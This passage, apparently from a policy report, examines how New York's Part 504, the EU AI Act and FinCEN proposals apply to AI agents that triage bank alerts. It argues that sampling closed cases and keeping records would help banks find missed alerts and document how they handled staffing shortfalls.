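New York's Part 504, in force since January 2017, requires banks and money transmitters that the state regulates to have written procedures for how staff investigate alerts, who decides the outcome and how they document the decision. These institutions must also keep testing whether their detection rules and thresholds still suit their risks. Each April the board or a senior officer must certify compliance, and the institution must keep the supporting records for five years.

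An early draft of Part 504 would have banned institutions from changing their monitoring on the grounds that they lacked the staff to review the alerts. The final rule dropped the ban, but it requires institutions to document any part of the programme that needs material improvement, along with their plans to fix it. A New York bank that sees its agent closing cases for lack of reviewers would be wise to treat that as needing material improvement.

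The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Their makers must build in automatic logging and design the systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, but many missed cases take longer than that to surface.

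Many triage agents fall outside these duties. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that triage emergency patients, and medical imaging software can qualify as a regulated product. But the entry on credit scoring exempts software for detecting financial fraud, and the Act does not treat tools used only for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure. The agent in the worked example would probably not be high-risk.

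The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems on the list and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An operator should confirm which date is in force for its system before relying on the delay.

### How strict the duties should be

If a regulator punishes every missed case but never a needless review, a manager is safest escalating everything and reporting anything doubtful. The Wolfsberg Group makes this complaint about current rules, and FinCEN's proposal reflects it. FinCEN quotes the Treasury Secretary's criticism of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" in past supervision.

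If looser rules, however, let banks close cases without documenting why, and regulators act only on systemic failures, bad closures may continue for years before anyone sees a pattern. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to withdraw recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. The senator is concerned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

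Penalties have continued while the rules have loosened. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its second action against the firm. But punishing wilful misconduct depends on evidence of what managers knew, and a bank that never examines its closed cases produces very little of that evidence. U.S. Bank's tests became evidence against it, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that the bank should not have run them.

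FinCEN's proposal partly addresses this by requiring independent testing and by holding banks responsible for resource problems they should have known about. It does not require the tester to open a random sample of closed alerts, so a tester could review the written procedures and the escalated cases, find both in order, and never see an alert that the agent had closed.

Suppose a bank had a duty to sample closed cases and respond to the results, but was not punished for each miss. It would have less reason to report everything, and it could no longer avoid finding out how many cases it missed. Sampling takes 100 of the 600 daily reviews in the worked example. The burden would be greater for a small bank with two investigators, which might need to share an auditor or collect its sample over a whole year.

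The records would also help a careful bank defend itself. Suppose its files show that the agent closed 60 cases a day without human review, that the head of the team reported this within a week, and that the bank hired another analyst the next month. Those files prove that the bank knew about the shortage and acted on it.
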